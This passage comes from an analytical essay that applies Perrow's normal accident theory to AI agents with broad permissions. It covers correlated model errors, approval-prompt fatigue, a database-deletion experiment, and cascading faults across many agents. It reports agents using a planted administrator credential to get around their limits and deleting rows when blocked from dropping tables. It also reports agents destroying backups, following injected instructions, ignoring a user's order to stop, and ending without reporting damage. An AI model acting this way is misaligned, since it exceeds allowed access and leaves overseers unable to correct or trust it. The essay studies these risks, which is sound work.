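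Mixing models helped, but not very much. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem for office work, because an event that surprises every forecaster pushes all their errors in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Questions with a fixed answer avoid this difficulty, but models from different companies still choose the same wrong answer on them more often than chance would predict, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

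Agents can also spread an error by trusting one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes this from agents independently reaching the same wrong decision. Both problems affect supervision. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a supervising model may share the biases of the agents it watches and may join the same feedback loops. If a firm adds one model to check another, both may therefore fail at the same time.

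### Earlier applications of the theory to AI

The first writers to apply Perrow's theory to AI mostly had simpler systems in mind. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy listed the things an AI system could affect and rated the coupling and complexity around each one. They then used a table to convert the two ratings into a risk of a system accident. They rated the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk. They rated the posts of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, as "catastrophic", although the worst damage they listed for Tay was to Microsoft's reputation.

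When an agent has access to both mail and payments, an analyst who scores each target separately could miss an accident that starts in one and ends in the other. Williams and Yampolskiy partly addressed this by advising analysts to repeat the scoring with the system's boundary drawn in different places.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart. They considered it already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed the output of one model to another, and they expected future AI to be both. Much of their evidence for complexity concerned the inner workings of models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output, and nobody could fully explain how it worked. Translation software had once consisted of separate steps with checks between them, but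 a single network had replaced them.

An opaque model has one of Perrow's marks of complexity, limited understanding, but if it only translates sentences for a human reader, it has few ways to affect anything else. It becomes part of a complex system when it can also send the translation, file it and pay the translator's invoice. Bianchi and colleagues foresaw that connecting models to other systems would raise the risk of accidents. They added two factors of their own, AI's easy availability and its limited accuracy. Both would increase accidents of every kind, so they do not help distinguish system accidents from ordinary ones.

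More recent work focuses on groups of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all. They describe six ways such groups fail, including errors that spread from agent to agent and agents that confirm one another's mistakes. Their 2026 report extends the analysis to agents from different organisations, where failures can arise beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games and developed collective biases that no individual agent had.

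### Failures in simulated workplaces

In the most direct test so far, which involved no attacker, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated office workflows and ran them 1,158 times with ten models from seven companies. In one workflow, several customer service agents could each compensate the same customer up to an individual limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. Total payments exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs.

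| Workflow | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents compensate one customer | Total exceeds the shared cap | 78% |
| Reviewer investigates an incident after a powerful executive blames a supplier | Reviewer wrongly blames the supplier | 20% |
| Discount request passes through several records | Final email misstates whether the firm has approved or submitted it | 25% |
| Agent asks a specialist agent for information on a user's behalf | User receives restricted information | 78% |
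| Agents choose a reviewer for a contract | Contract goes to a reviewer without the necessary policy evidence | 62% |

Choosing a better model would not have solved the problem, because the failure occurred with all ten models in four of the five workflows, and no model was safest in every workflow. The executive's power also mattered, since reviewers blamed the supplier in only 1.7 per cent of runs when an intern made the same false claim.

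The workflow with restricted information is the most relevant to broad permissions. The specialist agent had permission to read the records, but the user did not. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. An agent with broad permissions that serves a whole office would face this problem with every request, because it can read things that most of its users cannot.

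The rates do not measure how often real firms would have such failures, since the researchers designed each workflow to bring out a particular risk. For the same reason, the failures were not system accidents, which nobody anticipates. The customer service agents also had separate roles, so the study does not compare broad permissions with narrow ones. One agent handling all the compensation might have tracked the total more accurately.

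Interaction between agents can correct errors as well as create them, and many of the mistakes did not reach the end of the workflow. In the discount workflow, wrong information appeared in 96 runs, and later steps corrected it in 60 of those before it reached the customer. In the contract workflow, only 6 of 240 runs went wrong at every stage through to approval.

### Can agents make systems easier to understand?

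A system's complexity depends partly on what its operator knows. Williams and Yampolskiy note, following Perrow, that a process that seems complex to an inexperienced operator can become linear with experience. An agent can read the manuals for every system it uses and search months of logs in minutes, which few office workers would do. Before archiving the old price list, it might look up what the billing program does when the current list is missing, and discover the flaw that nobody in the office knew about. The system would then be less complex, in Perrow's sense, for the agent than it was for the people who ran it before.

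Ma and colleagues found some support for this. They gave an auditing agent the firm's policies and other documents, along with the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a failure they were looking for. The agent identified all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of these were real failures of another kind. The choice of model made a large difference, since one of the other models they tried found only 18 of the 44.

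Unlike an agent at work, the auditor had a complete record of what every agent had done and was examining events that were over. Manuals and logs are often incomplete. Of the 61 data-related failures that Tang and colleagues studied, 16 came from unspoken conventions or undefined values, which a manual is unlikely to explain. In Wu's 60-day backup failure, the diagnostic tools wrongly indicated that nothing was wrong.

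How well the people in charge understand the system also matters, because they may have to step in when the agent fails. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that as a system becomes more automated, its operators pay less attention to it and understand its behaviour less well. An agent that has run a firm's billing for two years may be able to explain every connection between the programs, but the staff may be unable to tell whether the explanation is right.

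Even an agent that can work out these connections may not do so before it acts. When Ma and colleagues used the model Kimi K2.6 as an auditor, it found 41 of the 44 failures. When they used it for the customer service agents, the payments exceeded the shared cap in all six runs, although the agents could look up what the customer had already received.

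## Are these deployments tightly coupled?

An agent that acts before checking the consequences does little lasting harm if people have time to stop it or a way to reverse what it did. This slack makes a deployment less tightly coupled, and it depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder deletes the price list that the billing program uses, instead of archiving it. If the file store keeps deleted files for a month and a clerk checks the invoices every Friday before they go out, the mistake takes a few minutes to fix. If the store erases files at once and the billing program sends invoices every hour, the same mistake sends customers wrong invoices before anyone arrives at work.

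Tight or loose coupling is therefore a property of a deployment, not of a model by itself. People may be able to reverse an agent's mistakes on some of the systems it works on but not on others.

### Speed, deletion and chained automation

Agents act faster than people can follow. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In each step, the model wrote for a median of 4.9 seconds and the tools ran for a median of 0.1 seconds. The median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, long enough for about 17 steps at that pace. Requests led to 10.8 tool calls on average, and one in ten led to 30 or more.

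The same logs also show a lot of slack. Sessions spent 92 per cent of their open time waiting for a person, although some developers had left a session open for days. Coding sessions like these are tightly coupled within a request and loosely coupled between requests. An agent that starts work from a timer or an incoming email doesn't have these pauses. Even with a person present, the longest uninterrupted runs are getting longer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

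Speed matters less if people can reverse the result, but many databases delete data immediately and keep no copy. A backup provides slack only if the agent cannot delete it too. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents in which databases were deleted, two of which also destroyed backups kept with the data. A backup stored in the same place as the original and under the same credential has a common-mode connection to it, because one command can destroy both.

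Slack also disappears when the output of one program starts the next. A wrong invoice used to sit in a clerk's tray overnight, and someone might notice it in the morning. Nobody designed that delay as a safeguard, so nobody is likely to replace it when an agent takes over the work. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) proposes checkpoints, where an output must pass a test before another part of the system uses it, and ways to return to an earlier safe state. The chapter surveys research problems and does not measure how often errors spread.

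Changing a setting can also start a chain of events. In Kafka, a system for storing streams of messages, an agent can shorten how long the server keeps messages. The server itself then deletes messages older than the new limit at its next check, by default within five minutes.

### Approval prompts as slack

Many agents ask a person for approval before they run a command or change a file. The work stops until the person answers, which is one of Perrow's signs of loose coupling, but the pause helps only if the person uses it to judge the action.

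Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

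The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But independent studies also find that people approve many actions without looking closely.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43 per cent among the others, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers who gave their agents more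 freedom also tended to approve more without looking, so approval prompts may provide the least slack where agents do the most. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, and the researchers did not observe what they approved.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who saw a prompt for every action approved 40.3 per cent of these overreaching actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and let through 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, mostly by approving them when asked.

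Part of the problem is that some approval prompts tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. It gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which looks routine although the script could contain anything. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference.

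People look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, but 3 per cent of its individual requests. Reviewing one plan may therefore provide more slack than answering dozens of prompts, although some people probably reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because the plan is dangerous.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent of sessions among newer users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. This can work for code, because developers can usually restore an earlier version, but it works badly for actions that take effect at once. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages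 from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to.

### An experiment on database mistakes

Kaya and colleagues studied whether the damage from an agent's mistake in a database is determined by the model, the restrictions on it, or the database engine (the program that stores the data and carries out commands). They registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before any pilot runs, and completed the study in November.

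The first layer of the experiment used no model. A script made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or running a clean-up on live data instead of test data. It ran them on four relational engines, which store data in linked tables: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers compared five permission arms:

- the default account, usually with administrator rights
- a least-privilege account based on the vendor's documentation
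- the default account behind a simple list of forbidden commands
- the default account behind a stronger list
- the least-privilege account behind the stronger list

They combined these with two recovery conditions, one with no preparation and one with the minimum backup the vendor recommends. After each mistake, they tried to recover the data with the engine's own tools.

In the second layer, agents worked on nine engines in 9,468 trials, with only the default and least-privilege accounts and no prepared backup. The agents ran on six open-weight models. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. Many tasks contained a trap. In one, the agent had to free space on a nearly full disk. In another, it had to summarize support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete orders.

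One record in fifty carried a legal hold. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent deleted or altered a protected record when the task did not call for it and the engine's own undo could not restore it. The main comparison used four of the models and 432 trials for each engine and account.

| Engine | Permanent loss, default account | Permanent loss, least privilege | Original records lost, default account | Original records lost, least privilege |
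|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No accounts | About 6% | No accounts |

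The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

Cassandra is the clearest evidence that coupling depends on the surroundings. With the default account, agents destroyed protected records in 14.4 per cent of Cassandra trials, about as often as on PostgreSQL or MySQL. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and restoring these snapshots undid every loss. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, which helped reduce its loss rate from 15.7 to 3.9 per cent. However, the researchers began recovery within seconds, while a real user would first have to notice the mistake. In the coding sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, one in ten waits for a person's next message lasted more than 20 minutes.

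The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from 3.0 per cent for one model to 16.8 per cent for another.

In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default account, the agent destroyed only the backup copy. Most of these trials used a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In the others, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. The original orders survived, but the agent had removed the slack that people would need after the next mistake, as the closed pump valves did at Three Mile Island.

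In the first layer, 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and engine caused permanent loss without preparation, and none did with the vendors' minimum backup. This confirms that the recipes work, but the test was easy because nobody had made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created was still there after the restoration.

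Least privilege reduced permanent loss on six of the eight engines that have accounts, but the effect was clear only on Valkey and Kafka once the researchers allowed for the similarity between trials. On those two it also ended the loss of original records, because it withheld the commands that had caused nearly all of that loss. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the loss of original records was almost unchanged because the account could still delete or alter individual records.

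When the database engine blocked the agent from emptying or deleting a table in the disk-space task, the agent sometimes deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Perrow counts alternative ways of reaching a goal as a sign of loose coupling, but they can also help an agent get around a barrier.

Some agents bypassed the limits on their own accounts. The researchers had planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables, and agents with least-privilege accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. Only 106 trials displayed the credential, so agents used it in nearly a quarter of the trials where they saw it. In 18 of the 24 trials, they used it to make a change that the task called for but their own account did not allow.

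Only three of the seven hypotheses met the rules that the researchers had set in advance, and two of those need qualification.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The same scripted mistake causes different permanent loss on different engines | Failed: 1 of 21 mistakes differed |
| Least privilege prevents more loss than a strong list of forbidden commands | Met for one of nine kinds of damage, largely because of how the researchers defined the account |
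| Prepared backups reduce permanent loss | Met on all four engines |
| Attempted damage varies more between engines than between models | Met on the original measure, but uncertain after corrections |
| Restricted agents use an administrator credential they find | Failed: 0 of 288 trials in the task designed for this, where no agent found the credential |
| More than a quarter of damaging trials end with a missing or misleading report | Failed: the estimate was 23.3% |
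| Agents follow hidden instructions equally often on every engine | Failed: the rate ranged from 0 to 44%, partly because many agents never read the instruction |

The first hypothesis may have failed because none of the four relational engines has a default undo for a deleted table. Cassandra and ClickHouse do have one, but they were only in the second layer. The researchers added the test of these two engines' undo after seeing the first results, so Cassandra's zero does not have the full protection of the registered plan.

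The researchers describe other limits. Each engine had only about a dozen independent tasks, and repeating a task usually gave the same outcome. The models completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey with the default account. The researchers had cleared MySQL's change log, which on a real server might have allowed some recovery. They make a database tool, and no person independently checked the automatic scoring.

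The loss rates come from small models, which is the main reason not to apply them to the agents that firms use now. The findings about undo are more likely to carry over, since a snapshot restores a deleted table whichever model deleted it. But a stronger model might make different mistakes, and Cassandra's snapshots don't cover every kind. It takes none before it alters individual rows, and its one permanent loss in the main comparison came from such a change.

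### How far can the deployer choose?

A deployer can largely choose how tight the coupling is for data in its own systems. It can turn on snapshots, keep backups under a credential the agent does not hold, and delay permanent deletion. If another company runs the service, the deployer depends on whatever undo the provider offers.

A staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, also adds slack if commands meant for the copy cannot reach the original. Valkey did not keep the two apart in the experiment. The researchers had put the live data in the database where every connection starts, and 23 of the 57 losses with the default account came from commands that agents meant for staging but ran in that database instead. Another 15 came from a command that empties every database on the server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate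 agents by restricting what their tools can reach, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

Undoing damage also depends on someone noticing it. After correcting for errors in their scoring, Kaya and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the trials in which the agent did damage ended without a usable account of what it had changed, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. They advise operators to compare the database with its earlier state instead of relying on the agent's report. If people notice the damage late, restoring an old copy may erase legitimate work done since.

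The deployer has much less choice once something leaves the firm. It can hold an email or a payment for an hour before sending it, but afterwards it cannot make a customer forget the message, and getting the money back may depend on the recipient or the bank. Disclosure is even harder to reverse, especially when the leaked information, such as a customer's medical history, cannot be replaced like a password.

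Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic had a model classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Working from limited information, the model classed 0.8 per cent of the calls as irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and judged that 73 per cent had some human involvement. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that makes 10.8 calls per request, the average in the coding logs, would take an irreversible action about once every twelve requests.

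An agent's broad permissions can connect a loosely coupled file store to a tightly coupled payment system. If the agent issues refunds using an incorrect price list, the firm can restore the list from a backup in a minute, but that does not recover the money already refunded.

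## Do wider permissions create dangerous combinations faster than errors fall?

An agent that can reach the payment system as well as the file store has one more place where something can go wrong, and a fault there can coincide with a fault elsewhere. Better models make each fault less likely. Which effect is stronger is partly a matter of arithmetic, which a small mathematical model can illustrate. Its fault rates are invented, not measured from agents.

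### Counting coincidences

Suppose an agent reaches *n* systems during a task. In each system there is a probability *p* of a fault, such as a misread record, a missing file or a program that falls back on old data. Suppose also that the faults are independent, so a fault in one system makes a fault in another no more likely. There are C(*n*,*k*) different groups of *k* systems, and the chance that every system in a given group is faulty is *p*ᵏ. The expected number of *k*-fold coincidences per task is therefore

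C(*n*,*k*) *p*ᵏ, which is at most (*np*)ᵏ / *k*!

The *np* in the upper limit is the expected number of single faults per task. Five systems form 10 pairs and 10 triples, while 40 systems form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

| Systems reached | Fault rate in each | Single faults per task | Pairs per task | Triples per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.00008 |
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.0195 | 0.0012 |
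| 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.00078 | 0.00001 |

If an agent goes from five systems with a 2 per cent fault rate to 40 with a 0.5 per cent fault rate, each system fails a quarter as often, but pairs of faults become almost five times as common and triples about 15 times as common. This is why broad permissions look dangerous. If the fault rate instead falls to 0.1 per cent, pairs are about a fifth as common as they were with five systems, and triples about an eighth as common.

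Independent faults do not lead to fewer but larger failures, because single faults and coincidences both become more frequent as *np*, the expected number of faults per task, rises. At a fault rate of 0.5 per cent, the 40-system agent has more coincidences than the five-system agent, but it also has twice as many single faults per task, so its owner would notice problems more often. At 0.1 per cent it has fewer of both. Among tasks with at least one fault, the share with two or more is 4 per cent for the five-system agent, 9.5 per cent for 40 systems at 0.5 per cent, and 1.9 per cent for 40 systems at 0.1 per cent.

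A narrow exception is that triples can rise a little while single faults fall a little, because five systems form unusually few triples for their number. With 40 systems at a fault rate of 0.22 per cent, single faults are 12 per cent rarer than with five systems at 2 per cent and pairs are 6 per cent rarer, but triples are about 30 per cent more common. For all three to fall when the number of systems grows eightfold, the fault rate must fall roughly tenfold.

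The model also counts every pair of systems as a possible accident, which overstates how connected most offices are. Suppose each system can interact dangerously with only two others. Five systems then have five dangerous pairs, and 40 systems have 40. If the fault rate is 2 per cent with five systems and 0.5 per cent with 40, dangerous coincidences fall from 0.002 to 0.001 per task, whereas they rose almost fivefold when every pair counted.

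*n* is the number of systems a task touches. When an agent holds 40 permissions but uses only five for a task, it has the same number of possible coincidences as an agent with five permissions. Experiments would need to measure how often agents use the rest.

### What would make severe failures more common

The simplest way for dangerous combinations to increase is for the agent to do more work. A cheaper and more reliable agent will probably get more tasks. If the agent with 40 systems and a 0.1 per cent error rate does ten tasks for every one the older five-system agent did, it produces 0.0078 pairs of errors in the time the older agent produced 0.004. Triples rise slightly too, from 0.00008 to 0.0001. NIST (2016), the US government's standards institute, describes the same effect in ordinary software. When the number of users grows sharply, parts that used to work start to fail because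 some new transactions contain combinations of values that nobody had entered before.

But more work doesn't by itself make failures fewer and larger. In this example, single faults rise fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4, faster than pairs or triples of faults. The firm has more failures of every kind, but it also does far more work, so each customer is safer than before. The total number of failures matters more to a regulator or an insurer than to the customer.

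Faults that are not independent make a bigger difference. Suppose that in one task per thousand the model misunderstands something basic, such as which of two companies is the client, and this causes faults in three systems at once. For the agent with 40 systems, each with a 0.1 per cent fault rate, triple faults become about a hundred times as common as they would be if faults were independent. Yet the average fault rate per system rises only to about 0.108 per cent, so someone who tests the systems one at a time would hardly notice the change.

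An agent with access to five systems could have the same misunderstanding, and it would then have just as many triples. A shared fault therefore doesn't show that wider permissions make coincidences more frequent. It does stop them from becoming rarer as the agent gets more reliable in each system separately, because one task per thousand still goes wrong in three places. Wider permissions also give the same misunderstanding more places to do damage.

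Severe failures could also become more common if a larger share of coincidences were dangerous. In the comparison between five systems at 2 per cent and 40 at 0.1 per cent, that share would have to rise more than fivefold to offset the fall in coincidences. This is plausible if the early permissions covered a calendar and a notes folder and the later ones covered payments and customer records. It is much less plausible if the firm connected payments first, since the later tools may be low-risk ones such as a weather service.

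Failures become both fewer and larger only when losses grow with an agent's reach. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would lose and by the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money within its reach. Severity depends on the chance that someone notices in time and can put things right. If the number of systems and the blast radius both grow eightfold, while pairs of faults become five times rarer, the expected loss from pairs rises by just over half.

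Multiplying the average likelihood of a harmful action, the average chance that it goes unnoticed and the agent's average reach underestimates expected loss when the three rise together. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single attack makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the logs that would reveal them and extends the agent's reach. The expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks set off only 3 per cent of all episodes but 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent. The parameters are illustrative, and the pattern depends heavily on the attacker. An ordinary mistake can still have some of the same effect, as when an agent misunderstands which company is the client, sends the wrong invoice and then reports that it sent the right one.

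### Shared faults across many agents

Having many policyholders normally protects an insurer, since one policyholder's fire has little to do with another's. Nagaraj and Lee ask when this protection fails for a group of agents. They divide the harm each agent does into an ordinary part, which is independent of the other agents, and a common shock, which hits all of them at once, such as a faulty update to a model they all use.

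In their numerical example, ordinary harm averages 0.15 per agent. In 3 per cent of episodes a shock adds 1 to each agent's harm, which raises the average to 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. They measure bad outcomes by the average over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, which banks call expected shortfall. In a very large group, ordinary harm averages out to 0.15 in every episode, so the worst episodes are the ones with a shock. These make up three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the average harm.

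Adding agents does not reduce the expected shortfall, which was 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. Without the shock, the expected shortfall falls towards the average of 0.15 as the group grows.

Suppose better models make single errors rarer, cutting the ordinary harm in the same formula by nine-tenths, from 0.15 to 0.015, but leave the shock unchanged. Average harm then falls by three-quarters, from 0.18 to 0.045. Expected shortfall, which measures harm on the worst days, falls by only about a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.615. Wider permissions increase the size of the shock, because the same faulty update does more harm when every agent can also make payments.

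This explains rare and severe accidents more convincingly than counting coincidences does, but it assumes that improvement does not affect the shock. Better models may also have fewer shared blind spots, and a firm can test an update on a few agents before giving it to the rest. If shocks became rarer at the same rate as ordinary errors, the expected shortfall would also fall by nine-tenths.

Using a different model for every agent would not necessarily remove the problem either. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. With their parameters, the worst 5 per cent of episodes average 0.292, compared with 0.173 for all episodes. They present the rise in deference as an untested conjecture. An experiment they cite, by Hansen and Lee (2025), gives some reason to doubt that agents defer strongly in the first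 place. In it, language models making trading decisions followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals.

### When faults spread

Faults can also pass from agent to agent, for example through a shared folder or credential. Suppose each affected agent has links to *c* others on average and passes the fault along each link with probability *q*. The product *cq*, called the branching ratio, is the average number of agents each affected agent passes the fault to. It resembles *np* in that wider permissions tend to raise *c* while better checking lowers *q*.

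The difference is that the branching ratio has a threshold at 1. Below it, faults die out. At 0.9, a single fault affects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... agents on average, which adds up to about ten, however large the group is. Above 1, a fault may still die out early, but if it does not, it reaches a fixed share *S* of the whole group, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cq* · *S*)

At a branching ratio of 1.2 the share is 31 per cent, and at 2 it is 80 per cent.

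Suppose each agent in a group of 4,000 has ten links and a 9 per cent chance of passing a fault along each one. The ratio, or the average number of other agents to which a faulty agent passes its fault, is then 0.9. The owner doubles the number of links, and better models cut the chance to 6 per cent. Each link is now a third less likely to pass on a fault, but the ratio rises to 1.2, and a fault that takes hold reaches about 1,250 agents. A slightly wider reach can therefore turn a minor fault into a disaster when faults spread, whereas it adds only slightly more pairs to the count of coincidences.

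Two routes that are each below the threshold can exceed it together. Nagaraj and Lee give technical links a ratio of 0.8 and add a second route, in which an affected agent persuades another by message, with a ratio of 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent can spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, neither route is strong enough and the fault dies out.

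Dividing the agents into isolated blocks limits the damage from a fault that starts in one place. At a branching ratio of 2, two blocks cut the largest outbreak from 80 to 40 per cent of the group, and sixteen blocks cut it to 5 per cent. This protection fails if an attacker starts in every block at once or if a messaging system connects the blocks.

Office systems don't fit the formula's assumptions that links are random and equally likely to pass on a fault. Many agents have very few links, while a shared credential store may connect to everything, which would make outbreaks easier. Later steps may also repair the damage, as they often did in the discount workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated. No one has measured a branching ratio for faults among deployed agents, so it is unknown which side of the threshold real firms are on.

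### Permissions that are safe apart and unsafe together

None of these calculations shows which combinations are dangerous. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, addresses this with rules that each list some capabilities and a further capability that becomes available when all of them are present. Spera starts with a set of capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions it meets, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is called the closure of the original set, which counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

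Three capabilities are enough for the proof. Spera leaves them abstract, but suppose they are these:

- *u*₁: read confidential documents
- *u*₂: send messages outside the firm
- *f*: disclose a confidential document to an outsider, which is forbidden

Suppose the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* possible. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, because the rule needs both. If an agent has both, the rule applies and the closure is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe. Safety is therefore non-compositional, meaning that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. This result needs a rule with at least two conditions, because if every rule had only one, anything the combined set led to would already follow from one of its members.

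Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, and security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. It matters in practice because a firm that reviews mail access in March and document access in June can make two correct decisions and still end up with an unsafe agent. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside, passing every permission check. According to *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), no attacker has to be involved, since separately authorised calls can add up to more authority than any policy was meant to grant.

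The theorem proves that two safe sets can be unsafe together. One example is enough to prove this, so the theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are. It also covers only what an agent could do, and an agent that could disclose a document may handle a million tasks without disclosing one.

Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several capabilities together. These are ordinary steps, like the one in Spera's example of a travel agent that needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. The figure makes it likely that such steps are common in agents' work, but it does not measure how many of them lead to harm.

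In this framework, taking a capability away can never make a safe agent unsafe, which supports least privilege. But this result depends on the framework's inability to represent permissions that prevent harm, such as permission to read the payment ledger and check whether a refund has already gone out. An agent that loses that permission may become more dangerous. Counting permissions is therefore a poor measure of risk if some of them let the agent check or reverse its own work.

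Splitting the permissions among several agents does not necessarily help either. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result for agents that exchange messages. Suppose sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2, while receivers 1 and 2 each run a dangerous program if their own number arrives and otherwise stop. Each of the four agents is harmless alone, and so are the pairs whose numbers don't match. A test that certified agents one at a time would have to approve all four to allow these safe pairs, but it would then also allow the dangerous pairs, such as sender 1 with receiver 1.

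Franco and Gershenson add that splitting work between agents can hide a dangerous combination. If one agent carries out both halves of a dangerous operation, a monitor that reads its record sees both. If two agents carry out one half each and separate monitors watch them, each monitor sees only a half that looks harmless on its own. A single monitor that reads every agent's record would see both halves, but this is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different firms.

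They also prove that checking a whole group can be extremely hard even when each agent is simple enough to check completely. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In the worst case, the time that known methods take grows exponentially. But the proof uses a specially constructed group of agents that act together as a computer, and a firm's billing agents are unlikely to resemble it. How hard dangerous combinations are to find in real systems is an empirical question, and software testers have long been collecting evidence on it.

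### Unforeseeable or merely untested?

Perrow attributes normal accidents to interactions that nobody anticipated, but some may be unanticipated only because nobody tried those combinations. If most dangerous combinations involve two or three conditions, a patient tester could find many of them in advance.

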